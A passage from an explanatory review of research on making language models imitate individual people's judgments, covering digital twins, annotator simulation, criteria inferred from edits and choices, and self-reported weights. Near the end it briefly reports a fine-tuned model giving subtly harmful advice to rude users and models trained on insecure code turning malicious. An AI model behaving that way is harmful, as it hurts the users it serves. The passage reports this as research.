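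Most of this gain came from the evaluation profile. Adding it to the other two profiles raised accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points, while adding the decision profile to the other two produced no detectable gain. But the improvement was concentrated in the purchase decisions, and the evaluation profile included what people had said they would pay for other things, so these results don't establish that information about what people value improves the twins' accuracy while information about how they reason does not. Ye and colleagues also had no control that added the same amount of other text. When they gave all 17 tasks equal weight, only the full profile's advantage over the raw history on GPT-5.4 mini remained statistically significant.

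Deng and colleagues made the link between the person and the prediction explicit. They had a language model propose kinds of evidence that might affect purchases, then kept the two that improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. These were restraint in spending, based on four survey questions, and a taste for distinctive brands, based on three. A written rule set when each should count. For example, the taste for distinctive brands counts only if the product is clearly mainstream or clearly unusual.

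They then tested GPT-5.4 nano on 30 new people and 20 new products. It correctly predicted 57.3 percent of the yes-or-no decisions when given the full survey history, and 62.3 percent when given the seven answers and the rule. Measured against the decisions the same people made in a later wave, its accuracy was 55.8 percent with the full history and 62.6 percent with the seven answers and the rule. None of the three other models they tried, including the full-size GPT-5.4, did detectably better with the full history than GPT-5.4 nano did with the seven answers and the rule.

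A model can have the relevant facts in its prompt and fail to apply them until someone tells it how. But a large gap remains, since the people agreed with their own earlier decisions 85 percent of the time. The rule is also the same for everyone, and only the evidence about each person differs. Like the shared features in a preference model, it can't represent someone who is generally careless with money but refuses to pay for bottled water.

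### Can twins replace people in an experiment?

Some researchers hope to use digital twins in place of human participants. Wang and colleagues tested this with 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each of which compares answers to two versions of a question. In the framing experiment, changing the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between each person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003, so the twins did not predict who would answer higher or lower than others.

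Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation of this kind was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction, so matching the average effect is largely separate from matching individuals.

A twin can get the average right because the experiment is famous and the model was trained on text about it. Peng and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one.

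Wang and colleagues also calculated how many human participants the twins could replace. If the correlation between twins' and people's answers is ρ, adding any number of twins can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most a fraction ρ². A study that has recruited only 90 percent of the people it needs can therefore make up the difference with twins only if ρ² is above 0.1, which means a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached that correlation. In 500 simulated attempts for each experiment, at its actual size, the twins never made up for the missing 10 percent.

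They then tried a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a more favorable case because a person's party is directly relevant. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. A newer version of Qwen came closer to the human averages than its predecessor but was slightly worse at matching individuals.

Twins based on interviews can have the same weakness. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office professionals about their work and asked both the professionals and their twins to evaluate ideas for new AI products. The twins approximated the overall distribution of responses but failed to replicate individual professionals.

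### The person's own pattern, or a stereotype?

A person's reasons often show up in the answers that don't fit the rest. For example, a conservative churchgoer might want stricter gun laws because a relative died in a shooting. A simulated respondent that relies on the stereotype will get most of this person's answers right but miss the one about gun laws. An interview that mentions the death helps only if the model gives the death more weight than everything it associates with conservative churchgoers.

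Across many people, this kind of error makes attitudes look more consistent than they really are. Park and colleagues measured how strongly their twins' answers to the General Social Survey correlated with one another.

| | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation that lies along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
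| Average strength of correlation with political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The richer information removed about 60 percent of the excess on each measure, but the twins' opinions were still more closely related to one another than people's are. Some of the remaining excess arises because people answer inconsistently, which weakens the correlations between their opinions. But on questions with ordered answers, people's first and second answers correlated at 0.76, and correcting for this inconsistency would raise the first human figure only from 0.12 to about 0.16.

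These measures describe the whole sample, so swapping the twins among the participants would leave them unchanged. Park and colleagues also compared each twin with its own person, in a sample of 200. Twins built from demographics matched the person on 61 percent of answers, and matched a model with no information about the person on 75 percent. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched the person on 73 percent and the no-information model on 64 percent. In a separate test, these richer twins agreed with the person slightly more often than with a prediction from demographics, by 3.6 points. Twins built from short paragraphs people wrote about themselves agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. So a twin with enough relevant information can move away from the demographic stereotype, at least on this survey.

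A simulated person may also fail to act on the opinions it has expressed. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent* (2025) describes simulated people, not copies of real ones, who answered short surveys about their preferences and their openness to persuasion, then discussed a topic in pairs. Each answer and each conversation looked plausible by itself, but some pairs who had reported opposite views and said they weren't open to persuasion ended up agreeing.

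The best evidence about reasons would come from changing a question and checking whether the twin's answer changes as the person's does. Park and colleagues' participants and twins took part in five experiments of this kind. The twins responded most strongly in the experiments where people did, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of effects. But the typical effect was 4.9 times too large for the twins given interviews and survey answers, and 8.2 times too large for the demographic twins. This is partly because the effects are measured relative to the spread of answers, and the twins' answers vary less than people's.

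Each participant saw only one version of each experiment, so we can't tell whether a twin changed its answer between versions when its own person would have. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people both versions, with enough time between them to forget the first, and check whether each twin changed its answer when its own person did.

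## Does it help to put the person's reasons into words?

Survey answers and verdicts mostly leave out the person's reasons. A developer could ask for those reasons and give the model an explanation with each verdict. Ye and Benton found that written assessments worked better than scores, but their expert was a language model, and people can be wrong about why they made a judgment.

### Explanations from the person who judged

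*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 professional annotators. They compared pairs of chatbot replies and judged which was more helpful or, in a second task, more harmless. They could also call a pair neutral. Each made 100 judgments per task, 4,200 in all, while software logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation and reached each verdict.

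The researchers then put one to eight of an annotator's judgments in a model's prompt and had it predict that annotator's verdicts on other pairs. Some prompts included the explanations, the logs or both. The model never saw an explanation for the pair it was judging, so it had to apply reasons the annotator had given for other pairs. The table shows the average accuracy of four models. Random guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

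| What the model saw of the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, explanations and logs | 46.9% | 51.0% |

He and colleagues report that adding explanations to verdicts gained an average of 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 points on helpfulness. Only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. The largest gain they report is 9.9 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments on the harmlessness task. The same set-up gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. Both of these gains are measured against a model given no examples, so they include whatever the model learned from the verdicts.

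The logs usually made the models do worse. It is hard to tell from a long list of mouse movements why someone preferred a reply, and the researchers suggest that a summary, such as how often the person reread a passage, might work better. The other three models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. All four are now old, and newer models may make better use of both logs and explanations.

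Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with reasons. Without examples, the models called only 1 or 2 percent of the harmlessness pairs neutral, while the annotators called 44 percent neutral. With examples, the models called 10 to 20 percent neutral. A model can gain a lot of accuracy just by learning that people often choose neutral. Always predicting an annotator's most frequent verdict worked about as well as the average set-up. It was 1.9 points better on harmlessness and 4.2 points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant.

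The researchers also looked at pairs on which an annotator had disagreed with the majority verdict. The models matched the annotator's verdict on 36 to 37 percent of them. Random guessing would match a third, so this is weak evidence that the models had learned anything specific to the annotator. In a better test, the researchers replaced the annotator's examples with another annotator's. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models had learned a little about the individual.

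Annotators who often disagreed with the others, or who often chose neutral, were harder to simulate. The link with neutral verdicts was especially strong on helpfulness, where the correlation between an annotator's share of neutral verdicts and the models' accuracy was −0.89. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so some of these people may simply have been inconsistent. Still, this pattern is discouraging for a developer who wants to copy an expert because the expert sees things that others miss.

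Explanations also take time. The annotators spent just under a minute on a verdict and about five more explaining it, so someone could give roughly six plain verdicts in the time it takes to give and explain one. In a prompt, the extra verdicts would help little, because accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples. Fine-tuning can use hundreds of verdicts, so plain ones might be a better use of the annotators' time there.

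### Training a model to explain like one annotator

The models in PersonaJudge were given explanations but had to produce only a verdict. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce both a verdict and an explanation. They used two datasets, each with four annotators who had explained every verdict. In the first, annotators read two statements and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, they rated how closely two texts paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5.

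The researchers first checked whether the annotators were recognizable at all. This is harder than it sounds, because four explanations of the same item mostly talk about the same things. They turned each verdict and explanation into a list of numbers e that represents its meaning, did the same for the item itself to get q, and scaled both lists to length 1. They then removed the part of e that points in the same direction as q:

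e′ = e − (e·q) q

A classifier given a single e′ from the first dataset picked the right annotator 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers then averaged e′ over many items by the same annotator, which tended to cancel out the details of individual items and leave the annotator's habits. With averages over 50 items, the classifier was right 96 percent of the time.

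Chen and colleagues then trained a model to imitate each annotator in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the annotator's own verdicts and explanations, by ordinary next-word prediction.
2. They built pairs of responses to the same item. The preferred response z⁺ came from the annotator they wanted to imitate, and the other one, z⁻, came from a different annotator who had reached the same verdict (or, in the paraphrase task, a rating within one point).
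3. They trained the model further to favor z⁺ over z⁻.

For the last step, let r(z) be the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes response z than it did after the first step. The penalty is

−log sigmoid(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

where β is a constant that the researchers choose. This is the penalty from the Bradley-Terry model, with r in place of a preference model's score. The rejected response isn't wrong. It is a perfectly good answer from somebody else, and the model learns what sets this annotator apart. The researchers call the method cross-annotator preference optimization.

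They measured how often the model's verdict matched the annotator's. They also showed another language model each generated response alongside the four annotators' real ones and asked which it most resembled. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model:

| Method | Same verdict, statements | Right annotator, statements | Same rating, paraphrases | Right annotator, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
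| Prompt with a profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then cross-annotator training | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the verdicts. The cross-annotator step made the responses more recognizable but left the verdicts about as good as before, as expected, since the two responses in each training pair have the same or nearly the same verdict. Much larger models did considerably better from a prompt alone, so part of fine-tuning's advantage here comes from the small size of the model. We also can't tell from these comparisons whether learning the explanations improved the verdicts, because the models learned both together.

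### Is the recognizable part reasoning or habit?

Much of what makes these annotators recognizable is their surface style. A classifier given only features such as length, variety of vocabulary, and the frequency of negations and words like "might" identified the annotator from a single explanation 50 percent of the time, not far below the 57 percent achieved using the explanation's meaning. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used "I" the most. The verdicts also help identify people, since one annotator chose "neither" more often than the rest and another chose "contradicts" more often.

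After Chen and colleagues removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the surface features, groups of human explanations remained almost perfectly identifiable. With a second small model, Llama 3.2, cross-annotator training made the output more recognizable even though its measured surface features moved slightly further from the annotator's. So the pattern includes more than the features the researchers listed. But the remainder still includes verdicts and favorite phrases, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a mixture of how people frame a problem and how they write.

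Some of these habits could well be criteria. Two annotators may both notice that a pair of statements uses the same words. One takes this as enough to conclude that the first statement implies the second, while the other checks the second statement for any detail that the first doesn't support. The annotator who checks will answer "neither" more often, and a model that picks up this habit has learned something about how that person decides.

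One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned the annotator's reasons. The first statement is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane." The second is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows this. The annotator objected that nothing specifies what shows that history repeats itself. The response from the model with cross-annotator training was that nothing mentions what the speaker truly thinks. Chen and colleagues count this as close to the annotator's reasoning, and it is closer than the response from the model that was only fine-tuned, which was just that both statements say history repeats itself. The model with cross-annotator training has the annotator's habit of looking for missing information, or at least of producing objections about it, but the information it identified as missing is different. If the two shared a reason, supplying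 the detail that the annotator asked for should also remove the model's objection.

### Criteria inferred from edits

Most people never explain their judgments, so developers often have a language model guess the reasons, as HumanLM did with the stances behind people's comments. For writing assistants, the corrections users make to the assistant's drafts are convenient evidence of those reasons.

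Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, called this problem PRELUDE and proposed a method called CIPHER. For each new task, CIPHER looks up similar past tasks, merges the preferences it inferred from them into one short description, and writes a draft to match. If the user then edits the draft substantially, the model writes a new description that would explain the edits and stores it for next time. The user can read and change the descriptions.

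GPT-4 played the user in most of the tests, with a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as brief bullet points for encyclopedia articles. CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. The version that reads five past descriptions inferred a preference closer to the correct hidden one than to any of the others in almost half the rounds. Guessing would be right in 20 to 25 percent of rounds.

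Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticized this test. Some of the hidden preferences, such as "clear", describe what the model would do anyway. A user who accepts a draft doesn't reveal whether it was excellent or just good enough, and the draft influences the user's final text. In their own test, the simulated user writes each text from scratch. Their method, PROSE, writes a text from its current description of the user, compares it with what the user wrote, revises the description and tries again. It then splits the description into parts and drops those that the user's other texts don't support.

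That last step guards against reading too much into one text, but it wouldn't remove a shortcut that appears in all of the user's texts. PROSE did 33 percent better than CIPHER on the researchers' measure. Combining PROSE with examples of the user's writing did up to 9 percent better than using the examples alone.

Both studies made the problem easier by using simulated users, whose hidden preferences had been written down in advance and so could certainly be put into words. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried simpler versions of these methods on 30 real people, who each edited ten summaries to suit children or busy managers. With simulated users, the drafts had needed less editing after a single round. With real people, drafts based on examples of their past edits were no closer to what they wanted at the end than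 at the start. Drafts based on a running list of inferred preferences did improve, but only eight people were in that group, and they seem to have simply cut sentences, perhaps because they were tired.

The inferred preferences lacked detail. GPT-4o correctly noted that a user had shortened the summary significantly, but it didn't record by how much, and later summaries were no shorter. It also wrote very little about which parts people had removed, or why. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would presumably write better notes. But an editor may delete a sentence because it is unsupported, is dull or repeats something earlier, and no model can be sure of the reason from one deletion.

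### Criteria inferred from choices

A choice between two texts reveals even less than an edit. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) nevertheless tries to recover written principles from a set of choices. A language model looks at some of the pairs and proposes principles that would explain them, such as a preference for concise answers. The method groups similar principles, tests how well each one helps a model reproduce the original choices, and keeps the best as a "constitution". (In constitutional AI, developers write the principles first and train a model to follow them.)

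The testing matters because a language model can find a plausible reason for almost any choice. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe a person who would prefer one answer to another, and then a person who would prefer the other. In one example, somebody asks whether brownies would be okay for a school cake drive. One answer says yes, and the other adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. The model inferred that a person who prefers the first answer values simplicity, and that a person who prefers the second is practical and wants logistical details.

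To check the descriptions, the researchers gave them to GPT-4o and had it pick the answer that each imaginary person would prefer. With the best model's descriptions, it picked the intended answer 91 percent of the time, and descriptions of people who liked the less popular answer were only slightly less accurate. A small model trained on the descriptions became better at adapting its answers to people with different needs, and ten real users who described their own needs found that this model suited them better.

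But these descriptions provide almost no evidence of why a particular person chose an answer. If a model can justify either choice about equally well, we learn almost nothing from a convincing justification of the actual choice. The participants in the choice blindness experiments also justified choices they had not made. An inferred reason is credible only if it predicts choices that the model hasn't seen.

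A list of principles can also be correct and still not settle the verdict. Suppose a model infers that an editor prefers supported claims, short texts and a calm tone:

| Principle | Text A: supported, long, breathless | Text B: unsupported, short, calm |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | ✓ | |
| Short | | ✓ |
| Calm | | ✓ |

A majority vote of the principles gives B, but a rule that puts support first gives A. A language model given the list will also choose one, using unwritten weights for the principles that may differ from the editor's.

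*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on three public collections of choices between chatbots' replies. Given the same principles, a language model and a majority vote agreed on only 73 percent of pairs. Two different language models applying the same principle to the same pair also agreed only 73 percent of the time on which reply it favored, while a single model agreed with itself 81 percent of the time.

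Their improved method, ICAI+, drops principles that seldom apply or predict badly, and rewrites borderline ones after looking at cases where they failed. This raised the agreement between the language model and the majority vote from 73 to 78 percent. The vote also became almost as accurate as the language model, matching 64.6 percent of people's choices compared with the model's 65.5 percent. That is an advantage because a vote lets the developer see exactly which principles decided each case. But 65 percent is not much when guessing would match 50 percent, even allowing for the disagreement among the many people whose choices these collections combine.

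### How much of a preference fits into words?

We can measure what written criteria miss by comparing them with a model trained directly on the verdicts. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* for 42 tasks in seven fields, using 2.8 million texts. The verdicts came from everyday decisions, such as which papers conferences accepted, which articles editors put on the homepage, and which stories readers voted for.

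For each task, the researchers built three models. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change breaks a test that used to pass. The second adds criteria in plain language, such as whether every step of a proof is justified. A language model scores each text on these criteria, and the second model learns from the verdicts how to weigh the scores. The third, the full model, also learns from the text itself, so it can respond to things that nobody has put into words.

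They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the preference that words capture is then

(AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 percent. The researchers give these overall figures by field:

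| Field | Share that words capture |
|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, journalism, law | at least 85% |
| Humor | about 85% |
| Creative writing, peer review | 61–66% |

The figure for humor surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain. Shares also vary within a field. In creative writing, words captured everything the full model could predict about which stories made editors' best-of lists, but only 57 percent of what it could predict about readers' votes. For academic papers, the share was 64 percent for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations.

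### Could the gap be a mistake?

The criteria model might have lost only because the researchers hadn't found enough criteria. They used four different methods to generate them and then estimated the value of those still missing, with a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of the criteria it proposed were new, then the remaining ones should add about

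G · μ / (1 − μ)

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, only about 0.001 remains to be found. This assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated limit of 0.668. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that using a perfect language model to score the criteria would add at most 0.031 on any task.

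The full model might instead have won by using shortcuts, so the researchers looked for these in three ways. They checked whether a feature carried information from outside the text, such as the time of posting. They checked whether it predicted votes only because both were linked to something else, as first-person narration might if horror prompts attract both first-person stories and votes. They also asked a language model whether the feature had anything to do with quality. To test the procedure, they planted artificial shortcuts, including a footnote mark on 55 percent of the popular jokes and 15 percent of the others, and it caught all of them.

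They then compared texts that were alike in the suspicious feature, deleted the feature from the text, or subtracted its effect from the models' scores. On the Reddit stories, such controls lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05. The researchers put the share that words don't capture on this task at 34 to 43 percent, so the controls narrowed the gap but some of it remained. These controls are much more thorough than usual, but they can still miss a shortcut that neither the researchers nor their algorithms had identified.

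It is also unclear whether the missing part is beyond words. Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria model didn't, and they could often say what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist at the end or a new idea. Language models may just be bad at recognizing these qualities. The figures also describe only the limits of automatically collected criteria scored by a language model. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an editor with time to think might write better ones.

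The bigger limitation for a model of one person is that the study is about groups. It divides a preference into what programs can check, what words can express, what people share but can't express, and a remainder that contains both noise and personal taste. An editor's private dislike of invented anecdotes would fall into the remainder, even if the editor applied it with perfect consistency. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of 0.46, so a single judge's taste might be easier to put into words. But this applies only to the part of that taste that other people share.

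Someone could run the same comparison on one person, such as an editor. They would test two models on new submissions, one trained on the editor's verdicts and another whose only inputs are scores on criteria the editor has written or approved. The editor would also have to judge some submissions twice, to measure how inconsistent their own verdicts are.

### What the written version is good for

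The criteria model predicts people's choices less accurately because of what it leaves out. Spangher and colleagues looked at cases where people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to the same question, and the two models ranked different texts first. The full model was right 1.4 times as often as the criteria model about which answer the asker accepted on a mathematics site, 1.5 times as often for stories, and 4.4 times as often for citations of academic papers.

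The omission could matter more if developers train another model to satisfy the written criteria. In a test with machine-written texts, the text the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria model's scores, while the text the criteria model scored highest ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the full model's. Text that scores well on the full model usually meets the written criteria too, but text chosen for the criteria is more likely to lack whatever they leave out. The researchers didn't train a model on either score, so we don't know how far the two scores would diverge if they had.

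On the other hand, a person can read a list of criteria and fix it. If a model infers "reject breathless prose" from an editor's archive, the editor can cross it out. If a fine-tuned model learned the same shortcut, the editor might not notice until it had let through a batch of calm, unsupported articles. A written list is also easy to change when the editor's mind changes, and it can work surprisingly well, as the analyst found when one paragraph of his positions beat two rounds of fine-tuning.

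But a person editing a list of their own criteria can correct only the mistakes they recognize. They might approve a criterion that sounds admirable but has never affected their verdicts, or cross out one that is accurate but a little embarrassing. A judge who leans toward sympathetic defendants, for example, would probably cross out "favor sympathetic defendants". After each correction, the developer should check whether the new list predicts the person's verdicts better or worse than the old one. If it predicts them worse, the person may be describing how they would like to judge. That might even be the better thing to copy, but the resulting model would not judge as they do now.

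A developer can use both kinds of model, and the most informative cases are probably those where they disagree. The developer could send these to the editor without revealing which model gave which verdict. If the editor agrees with the written criteria, the model trained on verdicts may have been following a shortcut. If the editor agrees with the trained model, the list of criteria is missing something or has the weights wrong, and the editor can use that text to try to describe the problem.

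## Does a learned preference carry over to new kinds of case?

A rule such as "reject unsupported claims" applies to any subject, but a model trained on an editor's verdicts about one subject may not have learned a rule that general. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested its judge on reworded and translated critiques, but those were still the same kind of case. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns against expecting language models to carry a standard over to new cases as we would usually expect a person to, because models can define a concept correctly and then fail to recognize examples of it.

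### From Latin to ancient Greek

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an AI assistant would pick up the tastes of characters in fiction. The researchers had a language model write conversations in which one character helps another with Latin or botany, for example by translating a Cicero letter or identifying a wildflower. The helper gives competent advice on both subjects and never states a preference. A second model turned the conversations into stories, adding body language to suggest that the helper enjoys one subject and dislikes the other. The researchers discarded any story in which either of two other models found a passage that named the helper's attitude outright.

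They fine-tuned copies of Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, on either 4,000 stories in which the helper likes Latin or 4,000 in which the helper likes botany. Then they asked each copy, in an ordinary chat, which of two tasks it preferred. They paired 20 Latin tasks with 20 botany tasks in every combination and in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. They did the same for three pairs of subjects that were not in the stories. The table gives the average probability of choosing the first subject in each pair.

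| Choice | Helper likes Latin | Helper likes botany | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin or botany | 81% | 22% | 59 |
| Ancient Greek or zoology | 84% | 28% | 56 |
| Cryptography or the study of fungi | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Linguistics or geology | 77% | 62% | 15 |

Before training, the model chose Latin over botany 36 percent of the time. The stories contain no stated preference that the model could repeat, and the model answers the test with a single letter, so copied wording can't explain the change.

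The Greek result is weaker evidence of a general preference than it looks, because some of the Greek and zoology tasks are near copies of the Latin and botany ones, with "Latin passage" changed to "Ancient Greek passage" or photosynthesis changed to animal respiration. The last two rows are better evidence, and the effect there is only a quarter to a third as large.

The researchers also ran the experiment with spreadsheets and emotional support, this time reporting results for control stories that give no hint of the helper's attitude. The control stories raised the probability of choosing spreadsheets from 36 to 43 percent. The probability was 66 percent after stories about helpers who like spreadsheets and 16 percent after stories about helpers who dislike them. When the model chose between logic puzzles and comforting entertainment such as romance novels, it chose logic 36 percent of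 the time after the control stories, 61 percent after the stories about liking spreadsheets and 32 percent after the stories about disliking them. The liking for spreadsheets carried over to logic puzzles much more than the dislike did.

The effect also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though it was smaller for Latin. GPT-4.1 chose Latin 43 percent of the time after stories about helpers who like it, 30 percent after the control stories and 15 percent after stories about helpers who dislike it.

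In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helper starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In conversations about situations not in the stories, the model gave harmful advice 16 percent of the time if the user became rude and never if the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users about 1 percent of the time. A small minority of examples can therefore teach a model a fairly abstract conditional rule. This is encouraging for an archive like the editor's, where only ten cases distinguished the real criterion from the shortcut.

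### Rules that nobody wrote down

A model can sometimes also state a rule it has learned only from examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". Each code stood for a famous city, such as Paris, and appeared in about 5,000 examples. When asked which city a code stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and the food there.

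The researchers trained other copies on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple mathematical functions. These models could write out definitions of most of the simple functions but had trouble with more complex ones. To rule out lucky guesses, they checked how often a model gave the same definition when asked about a different function. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but the experiment showed that a model can combine thousands of separate examples into one fact that appears in none of them.

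Jan Betley and colleagues applied the idea to models' own behavior in 2025. They fine-tuned models toward particular behaviors, such as choosing risky gambles, and found that the models could describe these tendencies without being trained to describe them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues ran their own versions of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). A model trained on risky gambles described itself correctly in every test response, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 82 to 85 percent of responses, depending on the training method. These scores compare the model's description with the behavior it was trained to show, not with a separate measurement of what it chose. The questions were also easy, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. An editor's criteria are harder to describe because they include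 several properties with different weights, which nobody could report in one word.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report such weights. They invented 100 decision-makers, most of them named after familiar characters, such as a Macbeth who was choosing a condo. Each option had five numerical attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a randomly chosen weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always picked the option with the higher weighted sum, a rule much like Hoffman's formulas for clinicians. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed the models the weights.

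They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used regression to estimate the weights the models were using. They asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer them from their earlier choices, and compared the reports with the estimates.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and the character's true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
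| Weights reported and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's report and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported and weights used, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

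This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn criteria from verdicts. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense or its knowledge of Macbeth. But the task was much easier than an editor's, because the five attributes were listed as numbers, the characters were perfectly consistent, and Macbeth's new choices were still between condos with the same five attributes.

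An accurate report doesn't prove that the model introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, as Plunkett and colleagues do themselves, that training may have stored a separate fact about the preferences, which the model retrieves when asked.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn to choose correctly long before it can accurately report how it chooses. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the same kind of choices. Early in training, the weights it used correlated with the true weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it used at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained it to report. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them gave reports that were negatively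 correlated with the weights they used.

A developer who asks a fine-tuned model for its criteria could therefore get a wrong answer even if the model has learned them well. Atkinson and colleagues also found a possible warning sign, which is low overlap between the parts of the newly trained weights that matter for choosing and those that matter for reporting. The overlap was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not, where 1 would mean the same pattern. So far, this sign works only for one narrow kind of choice.

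### A preference or a familiar type of person?

A model that generalizes sensibly beyond its training examples may have recognized a type of person instead of learning the individual's criteria. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, fine-tuning examples are clues about which character the model should play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how this could explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in general, since such code is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant.

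Applied to an editor, the idea is that the model uses the editor's verdicts D to guess the editor's type t, then predicts a new verdict v from what editors of that type usually do:

P(v | D) = Σ P(t | D) · P(v | t)

The sum runs over all the types the model knows. Suppose there are only two, with these chances of accepting a piece:

| | Strict news editor | Literary editor |
|---|---|---|
| Piece with an unsupported claim | 5% | 60% |
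| Well-supported first-person essay | 10% | 80% |

The real editor is as strict as any about unsupported claims but welcomes first-person essays, because the writer was there and can say what happened. Based on an archive that contains only news reports, the model assigns a 95 percent probability to the editor being the strict type. That type would accept a well-supported first-person essay with probability 0.1, and the other type with probability 0.8, so the model's predicted chance of acceptance is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 13.5 percent. A model that had learned to look for support, but had learned no preference about first-person writing, would accept the essay.

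The two hypotheses also predict different responses to a correction. Suppose the developer adds two first-person essays that the editor accepted. A literary editor is much more likely than a strict one to accept both, so the model's confidence that the editor is strict falls from 95 to 23 percent. That raises its estimate of the chance that the editor would accept an unsupported claim from 8 to 47 percent, even though neither essay involves one. A model that had learned the editor's separate criteria would change its verdicts on first-person essays but not on other pieces. After any correction, developers could check whether the model's verdicts on unrelated cases also changed.

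Real models can represent far more than two types of people, and training on hundreds of one person's verdicts could move a model toward a combination of views that matches no familiar type. Guessing a person's views from their type will also often be right, though it fails on the opinions that make that person unusual, as it did for the digital twins.

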